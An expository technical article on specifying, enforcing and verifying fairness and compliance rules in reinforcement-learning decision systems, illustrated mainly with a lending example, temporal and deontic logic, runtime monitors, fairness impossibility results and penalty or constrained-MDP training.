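# Fairness and compliance rules inside automated decision loops, and whether they can be verified

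## Decision loops, rules and what it means to verify a rule

A decision loop is a system that observes a situation, acts on it, and then meets new situations that its own earlier actions have partly shaped. Lenders, employers and advertising platforms all run such systems. When a bank refuses someone a loan, it changes that person's finances, which in turn affects the applications it receives the next year. Many decision loops now use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards actions that score well. The score usually measures something the owner wants, such as profit. Owners and regulators also want the loop to obey rules, such as treating two groups of applicants alike. This raises two problems: how to build such a rule into the loop, and how to tell whether the loop obeys it.

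The learned part of an automated decision system is often small. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), companies that use reinforcement learning in production confine it to a narrow component and keep the older controller, ranker or optimiser around it. In Meta's system for bidding on adverts, for example, the learner only tunes the parameters of an existing controller. So what is true of the learned component may not be true of the whole system.

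### The lender as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a decision loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. One example is a lender who decides on applicants one at a time. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) introduced a one-step model of how lending decisions change later credit scores. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) turned the idea into a simulation that runs for thousands of steps.

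In their simulation, the state is what the lender observes about the applicant, namely a credit score from 1 to 10 and membership in group A or B. The lender has two actions, approve and refuse. If the lender approves, the score rises by one if the applicant repays and falls by one if the applicant defaults. If the lender refuses, the score stays the same. Transition probabilities describe how likely each of these outcomes is. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the applicant reached that state.

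The reward is a × (y − 0.8), where a is 1 for an approval and y is 1 for a repayment. A repaid loan gives a reward of 0.2, a default gives −0.8, and a refusal gives 0. On a single loan, the expected reward from approval is positive only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above 80%. Over many loans, approving an applicant below that threshold can still increase the total reward, because a repayment raises the applicant's score and makes the next loan more likely to be repaid.

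A policy is the function that chooses the action from the state. "Approve everyone with a score of 7 or more" is a policy, and so is a neural network that outputs a probability of approval. A trace is the record of one run. For one applicant it might read: score 7, approve, +0.2; score 8, approve, −0.8; score 7, refuse, 0. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on safe and fair autonomous systems, gives the formal version. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards along a trace, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

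r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. From time to time the lender retrains on its accumulated traces and puts a new policy to work.

All of this depends on modelling choices. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) uses an earlier loan model in which a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay the next loan. The model also gives the bank and the applicant separate rewards. The applicant's reward is 1 whenever the bank offers a loan, regardless of what the bank later earns, and the fairness constraints apply to this reward.

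### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Two measures of group fairness recur throughout this field. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, requires equal rates among those who qualify. For a lender, those are the people who would pay the money back:

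P(approve | would repay, group A) = P(approve | would repay, group B)

Suppose twenty people apply, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The approval rates are 6/10 = 0.6 and 3/10 = 0.3, so the lender misses demographic parity by 0.3. Among people who would repay, both rates are 0.75 (6/8 and 3/4), so equal opportunity holds exactly.

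To reach demographic parity without refusing anyone in A, the lender must approve three more people from B, but only one of the seven it refused would repay. If it approves that person and two who would default, B's equal-opportunity rate rises to 4/4, which is 0.25 above A's, and the total reward drops from 1.8 to 0.4. If it approves three who would default, both groups have an approval rate of 0.6 and their equal-opportunity rates stay at 0.75. Both measures are then perfect, even though three people in B have debts they cannot pay.

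Hardt and his co-authors objected to demographic parity because it permits a lender to accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match, and because it can rule out a perfect predictor. A lender who knew who would repay would approve eight people in A and four in B, violating demographic parity by 0.4. Equal opportunity does not constrain approval rates among people who will default. Equalised odds, the stricter criterion in the same paper, also compares those rates, so it would catch the bad case above (0/2 against 3/6).

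The formulas use probabilities, but a running system produces counts. In Cano Córdoba's example, a company has interviewed three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from the first and two from the second. The hiring rates differ by a third, which is weak evidence of unfairness after six candidates but would be much stronger after 1,000. A usable rule therefore needs a tolerance and a horizon, such as "after 1,000 decisions the rates differ by at most 0.05". Wen and colleagues instead average over every state the policy will visit, discounting later ones, so two lenders that both promise demographic parity may mean different things by it.

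### Where a rule can enter the loop

Say the lender wants approval rates to stay within 0.05 of each other. Its engineers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the gap grows too wide. Or they could leave the reward unchanged and treat the problem as a constrained MDP, training the policy to maximise reward while keeping expected cost under a set limit. Both methods shape the policy during training, but neither checks its decisions afterwards, before they reach the applicant.

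Other methods act while the system runs. A shield is a component outside the policy that lets each decision through or replaces it so that the rule holds. A norm base is a set of obligations, permissions and prohibitions that engineers keep outside the agent and that the agent consults as it acts. It suits rules with exceptions and conflicts better than a single number does.

The lender can also leave the loop unchanged and check it afterwards, from the policy itself or from its traces, or let an outside auditor do so. Such a check changes nothing until somebody acts on the result. Engineers sometimes intervene earlier, by re-weighting the training data or adjusting its labels.

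### Four meanings of "verified"

To verify a rule is to establish that it holds, either by proof or with a stated statistical confidence. The difference is a real one. As *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) puts it, worst-case guarantees cover even the most extreme scenarios, while probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events. A larger confusion lies in what exactly has been established. When a lender announces that its system is "verified fair", it could mean any of four things:

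- the rule is correctly written;
- the component that enforces the rule is correct;
- the whole system obeys the rule in a model;
- the deployed system obeys the rule in the world.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to keep these apart, although it is about software in general. It distinguishes three gaps. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. A model gap is a difference between the real environment and the description of it that the checkers used. An evaluation gap occurs when a check passes a program that breaks the written rule even in the environment as described. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two.

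Whether a fairness rule is correctly written depends first on what it is supposed to capture. US fair-lending law, as summarized in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, prohibits disparities in loan pricing that do not arise from differences in credit risk. This standard differs from both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The audit also describes a miscalibrated risk model that the lender could correct by adding race and gender as inputs, but doing so would break the law. Plain mistakes in writing rules are also common. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined an Amazon Web Services code library that already had machine-checked specifications and found non-trivial bugs in those specifications. A check for vacuity, meaning properties that hold only because nothing ever tests them, found some of these bugs.

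The claim that the enforcing component is correct tends to deserve the most trust. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and large parts of it have a machine-checked proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviewed the problems found in CompCert and found none in the verified parts. The problems were in the specification and in the unproved code around the proof, mostly in the last stage, which prints the instructions.

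A system can break a rule even when the component that enforces it works correctly. For example, suppose a filter keeps the approval gap between two groups under 0.15 in every monthly batch. In January, 81 of 90 applicants from group A and 8 of 10 from group B get loans, a gap of 0.1. In February, when money is tight, 2 of 10 from A and 18 of 90 from B get loans, so there is no gap. The filter kept the gap under 0.15 in both months, but over the two months combined the lender approved 83% of group A and 26% of group B, a gap of 0.57.

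Analysing the whole loop as an MDP would expose that problem, provided the MDP describes how many people from each group apply and when. Every result of this kind applies to the real system only if the model describes it correctly. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) write in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield keeps decisions safe "within the assumed model". A lender could validly prove that its policy is fair over ten years on the assumption that refusals leave credit scores unchanged. If refusals in fact push people into expensive credit, the proof does not show that the policy is fair in practice.

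The claim about the world can be false even when the rule is well written and the enforcing code has no bugs. For example, the lender could adopt equal opportunity, with the right formula, and build a monitor that correctly computes the gap from its loan records. Those records show repayment only for people who received a loan, a limitation that researchers call selective labels. Everyone who repaid a loan was approved for one, so the approval rate among them is 100% in both group A and group B, and the monitor will show a gap of zero for any policy. If the lender in the table had approved just one of the four creditworthy people in B, the true gap would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the monitor would still show zero.

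Valdrighi and colleagues proved this and then measured the effect in their lending simulation. Three learning algorithms that applied a limit of 0.05 to the gap measured on approved applicants ended with true gaps between 0.30 and 0.41. An algorithm with no fairness rule reached 0.38. Their remedy is to predict the missing repayments and approve more of the doubtful applicants, so that the predictions are based on wider evidence. This reduced the gap to 0.03, but the total reward fell from about 1,630 to about 1,250. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it needs no repayment data.

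Kallus and Zhou had already shown in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) that a lender who equalises opportunity using data on past approved loans can remain unfair to applicants as a whole. In their synthetic example, the adjusted policy held the disadvantaged group to a higher standard than fairness among all applicants would require.

The population also changes once a policy is deployed. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines whether the best compromise between the lender's loss and fairness on historical data is still a good one after people have reacted to it. Sometimes it is not, and a fairer policy would have served both sides at least as well. On credit-score data, this happened to policies that gave fairness only a small weight, under a cost scheme in which refusals cost the lender nothing.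 The paper also shows that if the lender's loss counts prediction errors, it can shrink because applicants have become less creditworthy, so a falling loss after deployment is weak evidence that anyone is better off.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that proving a property of a neural network as a mathematical function does not prove it for the deployed network, because the deployed network computes with rounded numbers in an order that depends on the hardware.

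Krentsel and colleagues accept that the requirement and model gaps can both be eliminated for a sufficiently closed task. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, because its correct output can be stated exactly and every possible input can be listed. This covers only the sum, and timing or power use would need further requirements. The possible inputs to a lending decision can't be listed in this way. For open systems, they recommend continuing to gather evidence after deployment and revising the rule or the model when the evidence contradicts it. For a lender committed to equal opportunity, some of that evidence has to come from loans to people its policy would have refused.

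## Writing a fairness or compliance rule so that a machine can check it

A specification is a rule written precisely enough for a machine to check whether a trace or a policy obeys it. Laws and company rules are rarely that precise, so someone has to decide what the wording leaves open, and every later check relies on those decisions without testing them.

### From a traffic law to a formula

Many traffic rules translate well into a form a machine can check. Neufeld's doctoral dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), gives the example that drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe.

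The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace, in which each state carries labels such as "red" for a red light. Besides ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), LTL has operators for time:

- G p means that p is true in every state from now on.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later point.
- X p means that p is true in the next state.
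- p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p stays true until then.

A first draft of the traffic rule is

G(red → ¬proceed)

which means that whenever the light is red, the car does not proceed. This leaves out the right turn, so the engineer adds it as an exception:

G((red ∧ ¬(right ∧ safe)) → ¬proceed)

No sensor reports "safe". Neufeld suggests that moving within one metre of another object could count as unsafe, as one of possibly many conditions. If it is the only one, the rule becomes

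G((red ∧ ¬(right ∧ ¬near)) → ¬proceed)

A machine can check this against a car's log, but in writing it the engineer has made several decisions that are not in the law. The formula lets a car turn right in front of a fast cyclist three metres away. It also requires a car to stop halfway across the junction if the light turns red at that point, since driving on would count as proceeding at a red light. Replacing "proceed" with "enter the junction" would fix that. Someone also has to decide how often the car records its state, because a log with one entry per second can miss a short violation.

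Small differences in the operators matter too. The formula (¬proceed) U green, which looks like a natural way to write "wait for green", is false if the light stays red forever, even if the car never moves.

Another difficulty is that LTL labels normally describe states, while many laws concern actions. Neufeld works around this by describing an action by the states before and after it, so that "stop" becomes driving ∧ X(¬driving). This works for stopping but fails for a duty to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into your lane. If "sound the horn" becomes swerve ∧ X(¬swerve), a driver who stays silent complies whenever the other car stops swerving, and a driver who honks violates the rule if the other car keeps swerving.

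### Obligations, exceptions and broken duties

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its notation, O(p | q) means "p is obligatory when q is true". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, O(¬p | q). A permission can be the absence of an obligation to the contrary, or the law can grant it expressly. An express permission often works as an exception, like permission to turn right at a red light. A trace violates O(p | q) if it contains a state where q is true and p is false. No trace can violate a permission, since a driver who may turn right is also free to wait.

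Neufeld proved that no LTL formula can express "p is obligatory when q". Suppose such a formula existed and was true of exactly the traces that comply with the obligation. Its negation would have to mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Every trace complies with a permission, so the negation would be true of every trace. The formula and its negation would then both be true of any trace that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

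The proof concerns stating the norm, but LTL can still describe the traces that comply with it. For a single obligation, G(q → p) does this correctly. A checker that only sorts traces into compliant and non-compliant needs nothing more, though problems arise when norms interact.

Engineers can write exceptions in by hand, as in the traffic rule. If two obligations conflict and one takes priority, they can add a condition to the weaker one so that it applies only when the stronger one does not. This is manageable for a few rules, but in a long legal code one new exception may mean rewriting several formulas. Neufeld automated the work with an algorithm that checks every combination of labels with a theorem prover for deontic logic and outputs a formula that excludes the combinations that violate the norms. The number of combinations doubles with each added label, so twenty labels give about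 a million.

The output also omits the reasons behind the rule. In one of Neufeld's examples, the norms are that people should save electricity when a room is empty and that having the lights off counts as saving it. The algorithm turns them into G(¬(on ∧ empty)). An auditor who reads only this formula can't tell that the rule is meant to save electricity.

A harder case is the contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only when somebody has broken another duty. The standard example in logic is that you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to do it gently. Neufeld illustrates the problem with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore and takes them to market. The merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market passes through one. When it enters a dangerous area, it should negotiate with the bandits there by unloading its goods.

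This rule has two versions in LTL. One, G(¬danger), keeps the merchant at home forever. The other, G(danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)), requires it to unload whenever it is in danger, but then its most profitable route goes through both dangerous areas, including one it could have avoided. People would want the merchant to enter danger only when it has no choice, and then to negotiate. An LTL formula can't express this preference because it only divides traces into good and bad, without ranking the bad ones. Neufeld worked out the routes by hand rather than training an agent, but the result follows from the formulas.

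Some duties of this kind cause no trouble. Suppose a lender must answer applications within 30 days or else waive its fee. If the waiver legally counts as full compensation, a trace with either outcome is acceptable, and LTL can describe that. The case is different if a lender must keep applicants' data private and must notify them of any leak. A lender that leaked data every day would be unacceptable even if it always sent the notices. Neufeld's remedy is a "normative supervisor", a module that reasons in deontic logic while the agent acts.

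Some obligations also need a probability, because no agent controls everything that happens to it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine deontic logic with probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can set bounds on the probability of an event. In one of their examples, an agent ought to ensure, with probability at least 0.5, that it reaches its goal and avoids a pit. They concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but note that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components. The basis for a lender's 0.05 threshold on its approval gap is less clear.

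### What a monitor can enforce from a single run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps a program has taken so far and can stop the program before the next one. Whether a run breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step must be able to undo the violation. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps.

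Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. The red-light rule is one. Another is Schneider's example that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. To check this rule, the monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file.

A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. For example, G(apply → F decide) means that every applicant eventually gets a decision. A monitor of this kind cannot enforce that property, because the decision might still come however long an applicant has waited. Schneider discusses a similar rule from commerce, that a customer who has paid must receive the service. The nearest enforceable rule is that a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing else before providing the service, but a seller who takes the money and then shuts down also obeys this rule.

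Adding a deadline turns the lending rule into a safety property, since 31 days without an answer is a definite violation. But Schneider points out that a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce a deadline in clock time, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could meet the lender's deadline by issuing a decision on the thirtieth day, but the monitor would then be making loan decisions itself.

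Other rules concern all of a system's possible runs taken together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave these rules their name and the example of a service whose mean response time must be under one second. If the limit applies to each run separately, each run can be checked from its own trace. If it applies to the mean over all runs, a slow run may be acceptable provided that the others are fast enough, so a single trace can't show whether the service complies. A lender can likewise require an approval gap of at most 0.05 in every run, or only on average over all possible runs.

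Blocking bad decisions removes some of a system's possible behaviours, which never breaks a safety property but can break a hyperproperty. Suppose a bank's guidelines let staff either approve or refuse borderline applicants, whichever group they belong to. Software then replaces the staff and approves every borderline applicant from group A but refuses every one from group B. The guidelines allowed each of these decisions, so any safety property that held before still holds, but the two groups no longer have the same possible outcomes.

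The red-light rule was fairly easy to write, partly because it concerns one car, a violation happens at a definite moment, and cameras and distance sensors can supply most of the labels. Neufeld acknowledges that a complete traffic code is much harder. Checking the red-light rule also doesn't require knowing how other drivers behaved at other lights, whereas most fairness rules compare people with one another.

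### Where fairness rules fall

How a fairness rule is worded decides whether it is a safety property:

| Rule | What the checker compares | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants in this trace received similar decisions | Pairs of past decisions | Safety property |
| The model would treat any two similar applicants similarly | All possible pairs of applicants | Hyperproperty |
| After the first 1,000 decisions, the approval rates in this trace never differ by more than 0.05 | Running counts | Safety property |
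| Both groups have the same probability of approval | All possible runs | Hyperproperty |
| This applicant would have received the same decision as a member of the other group | A real run and an imagined one | Hyperproperty that also needs a causal model |

The first two rows are versions of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. *CertiFair* (2022) explains that the version about the model is a hyperproperty because it takes a pair of applicants to show that a neural network is unfair. Joining two copies of the network into one larger network that takes both applicants as input lets standard verification tools search for a pair that violates the rule. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) automates a variant of this check that accounts for the network's confidence in its outputs.

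*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores every past decision and, when a new one arrives, looks for similar applicants who were treated differently. It takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, even for models with more than 350 million parameters. Finding a violation proves that the model is unfair by this definition, but the model may still be unfair if the monitor finds none, because the applicants whose cases would reveal this may never have applied.

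Detecting such a violation is easier than preventing it. Suppose a lender counts two applicants as similar if their credit scores differ by at most 10 points. It refuses someone with a score of 600 and approves someone with 620, which the rule allows because they are 20 points apart. Then a person with a score of 610 applies. This person is similar to both earlier applicants, so either decision would treat two similar people differently. The rule is a safety property, so Schneider's monitor could enforce it by shutting the lender down, but a monitor that must let the lender continue has no acceptable decision left. Gupta and colleagues note that rules of this kind are difficult near the boundary between outcomes, which is one reason they check the decisions that actually occur.

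Checking group fairness takes much less memory. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a monitor can track the observed rate of an outcome with one stored number, but it cannot determine the rate over an infinite run without assumptions about how the process develops.

A trace can provide only an estimate of demographic parity or equal opportunity. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification language that covers both criteria, and monitors that update the estimate and its margin of error after every observation. The paper assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, which is an MDP without the choice of actions, but the monitors don't need its transition probabilities.

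In a rule, "with 95% confidence" could mean that the margin of error is right with probability 95% at each moment taken separately, or that with probability 95% it is right at every moment of the run. Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor with only the first, weaker guarantee will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever. A regulator who checks the dashboard every day and acts on any alarm needs the second guarantee.

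Where a model of the system is available, logics for probabilistic hyperproperties can state these rules exactly. Ordinary PCTL refers to one run at a time, so *HyperPCTL* (2018) extended it to compare probabilities across several runs. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) developed a logic of this kind for MDPs. Checking its formulas is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case, but the paper gives methods that can prove or refute many useful formulas.

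Counterfactual fairness, the last row of the table, compares what happened to an applicant with what would have happened if the same person had belonged to the other group. No log contains the second outcome. Changing the group label in the data and running the model again is not enough, because group membership may also have influenced the person's income, address and credit history. The specification therefore has to include a causal model of those influences, and any verdict depends on whether that causal model is right.

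### Fairness criteria that conflict

Once a lender has written several fairness rules precisely, it may find that no policy can satisfy all of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for three conditions on scores that estimate a probability. In lending terms, they are:

- In each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. This is calibration.
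- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or if both groups have the same base rate, which here means the same share of people who would repay. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

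p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

which rearranges to

y = (1 − x) · p/(1 − p)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the conditions hold approximately, one of the two special cases must hold approximately, so small tolerances do not remove the conflict.

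Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related result for yes-or-no decisions:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a lender, PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR is the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused, and FPR is the share of would-be defaulters who are approved. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs have to differ. Take 100 applicants from each group:

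| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved, and would repay | 72 | 36 |
| Approved, and would default | 8 | 4 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay (PPV) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved (1 − FNR) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved (FPR) | 8/20 = 40% | 4/60 ≈ 7% |

Equal opportunity holds here, and an approved loan is equally likely to be repaid in either group, but a would-be defaulter from A is six times as likely to get a loan as one from B. The lender could close this gap by approving 20 more would-be defaulters from B. Only 60% of approved applicants in B would then repay. With a reward of 0.2 for each repaid loan and −0.8 for each default, the lender's total reward from B would fall from 4 to −12. Demographic parity also fails, with approval rates of 80% in A and 40% in B. The equation allows one exception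 to the FPR gap: if every approved applicant repays, the FPR is zero in both groups.

Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool that met Northpointe's standard had to have unequal error rates. More testing could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were defending different specifications of fairness. The base rates are also open to question, since data on reoffending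 depend on whom the police arrest.

These results treat base rates as fixed, but in a decision loop they can change. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Somerstep and colleagues that the conflict between common fairness criteria can disappear when decisions affect the population. Lending can also widen the gap between the groups.

### Rules that hold at every step and do harm later

In the previous section's example, the original decisions approve six of the ten applicants in A and three of the ten in B, and all nine borrowers repay. If credit scores move by one point per loan, as in the lending simulation, the average score rises by 0.6 in A and by 0.3 in B.

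To satisfy demographic parity, the lender has to approve three more people from B, of whom at most one would repay. If one does, B has four repayments and two defaults, and its average score rises by 0.2. If all three default, the average does not rise. In both cases the lender satisfies the rule exactly, but B gains less than it would have without the rule, and A moves further ahead. In the next round of applications, the lender will have to relax its standard for B further to equalise the approval rates.

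*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2018), the source of the one-step lending model, drew attention to this problem, and D'Amour and colleagues examined it again in 2020. According to Valdrighi and colleagues' summary of this work, imposing fairness at each round may fail to produce fairness over the whole period and can even harm the disadvantaged group.

Demographic parity can help or harm the additional applicants it leads a lender to approve, depending on how likely they are to repay. In this scoring model, a loan to someone with probability p of repaying changes their score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. That is a gain whenever p is above 50%, well below the lender's own threshold of 80%. Approving people with a 70% chance of repaying therefore costs the lender some money now but raises those applicants' scores on average, while approving people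 with a 30% chance lowers their scores on average.

Valdrighi and colleagues give a condition under which a stronger emphasis on fairness also benefits the lender. The condition is that approving disadvantaged applicants who are exactly at the lender's threshold leaves them in a state that costs the lender less in future than refusing them would. If this holds, then for any policy that gives fairness too little weight, there is a fairer policy that is better for at least one side and no worse for the other.

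This result uses a Rawlsian measure of fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which depends only on how the worse-off group fares. Demographic parity is an egalitarian measure because it measures the gap between the groups, and a lender can narrow that gap by refusing more people in A. For egalitarian measures, the result also requires that the lender's gain on B outweigh its loss on A. The rule "treat the groups alike" therefore doesn't specify whether the lender may comply by making one group worse off.

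Another approach is to write the long-term goal into the rule. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines long-term fairness by the difference in expected future rewards between groups. It finds that short-term fairness requirements can conflict with this goal, though one of them, which it calls benefit fairness, does not have to.

A rule of this kind is closer to what people mean by treating a group fairly, but it is harder to check. It is a hyperproperty because it concerns an average over possible futures, so the lender has to estimate it from a model or many traces. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) develops monitors for populations that change in response to decisions, a case that earlier fairness monitors did not cover. A lender that uses a step-by-step rule because it is easier to enforce still needs to track group B's credit scores.

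## Putting the rule into training: penalties and constraints

A lender with a written rule can try to train its policy to follow it. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. Other methods limit violations, either on average across runs or in every run.

### Fixed penalties

Let r be the reward for a step and c its cost, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With a fixed penalty, the learner maximises the total of

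r − λc

where λ is a number that the engineer picks before training. The result is still a single score, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

λ is the amount deducted from the reward for each violation. Suppose a lender must answer every application within 30 days, and each late answer saves it 0.3 in staff costs. The best policy is to answer late every time if λ is 0.2, and never if λ is 0.4. In reality, the number of violations at a given λ depends on facts the engineer doesn't have, because some late answers save more than others. So engineers usually train with several values of λ and compare the results.

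Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a design record for software that trains AI agents, adopts penalties of this kind. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a critical violation immediately ends the training episode (one run of the task). The software also logs every violation for audit. The record says that agents will learn that violations are penalized, but it reports no test of how well they comply after training.

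A policy trained only on a penalty can avoid it by doing nothing. For example, a lending policy penalized only for the gap between two groups' approval rates could refuse everyone, since both rates would then be zero. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. When they trained language-model agents on a penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every training run.

They keep the reward for finishing the task and add a penalty for specific forbidden actions, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. They also reward the compliant action and start training with a few demonstrations of it. On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents that learned only from the outcome broke a rule in nearly every episode. With all three changes, violations fell almost to zero and task success stayed high.

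Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real commands on a computer. The penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, but the agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without it. Li and Shi acknowledge that the result is therefore weak evidence about more capable agents.

A penalty can also fail to bring a policy within its limit. Valdrighi and colleagues, whose corrected method reduced the true gap in simulated lending to 0.03, start their penalty when the estimated gap passes 0.025, half the limit of 0.05, to leave a margin for errors in the predicted repayments. They tried the same method in a simulation of admissions to a preparatory course for a Brazilian school exam, where the gap was the difference between two groups in the share of students able to pass. The limit was the same, but no method reduced the gap below 0.12. Even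 a learner with access to every student's true result did no better, because students' chances of passing depended heavily on where they started. Training still produced a policy, so the violation could be found only by measuring the gap.

### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrangian method

A constrained MDP states the limit directly. The learner looks for the policy that has

the highest E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

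where E means the expected value over all the runs the policy might produce and d is the budget. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) notes that most definitions of fairness can take the form of a constraint.

Demographic parity is an example. Suppose half of all applicants belong to each group, whatever the lender does. Let each approval have a cost of 2 in group A and −2 in group B, and let each refusal have a cost of 0. The average cost per applicant is then the approval rate in A minus the rate in B. In the earlier example, with six approvals out of ten in A and three out of ten in B, it is (12 − 6)/20 = 0.3. To keep the gap within 0.05 in both directions, the lender needs two constraints, one limiting the average cost to at most 0.05 and the other limiting its negative to at most 0.05.

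The standard way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method. It combines reward and cost in one expression:

L = E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

For any fixed λ, maximising L is the same as training with a fixed penalty, because λd is a constant. The difference is that λ, now called the multiplier, changes during training. After each batch of experience, the software measures the average cost Ĉ and sets

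λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

where η is a small step size. If the policy is over budget, the price of a violation rises, and if it is under budget, the price falls. The engineer therefore chooses d, which has a meaning outside the software, and leaves λ to the algorithm.

Some proposals use this framework for rules that are much harder to measure than an approval gap. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to software that recommends behavioural-health support, with a limit on emotionally inappropriate or unsafe recommendations. They ran no experiments, and they say the proposal would be significantly stronger with a guarantee that the software stays within the limit with a stated probability.

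### Why no fixed multiplier is enough

The Lagrangian method has a weakness that shows up even in a problem with one state and two actions. Action A has a reward and a cost of 1, and action B has a reward and a cost of 0. The average cost per step must not exceed 0.5.

If the policy takes A with probability p, its expected reward and its expected cost are both p. The best policy within the budget has p = 0.5. The Lagrangian is

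L = p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ

When λ is below 1, L is highest at p = 1, so the agent always takes A and uses twice its budget. When λ is above 1, L is highest at p = 0, so the agent always takes B and earns nothing. When λ is exactly 1, L is 0.5 for every p, so maximizing L does not favor the optimal policy over any other.

The multiplier update doesn't settle on the right policy either. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.6, so λ rises by 0.3 after each round of A and falls by 0.3 after each round of B. The multiplier goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2 forever. The agent takes A in the first four rounds and then alternates between B and A. Its average cost is 0.7 over the first 10 rounds and 0.52 over the first 100, and it approaches 0.5. The sequence of actions is close to optimal, but an engineer who stops training at any point and deploys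 the current policy gets one that always takes A or always takes B.

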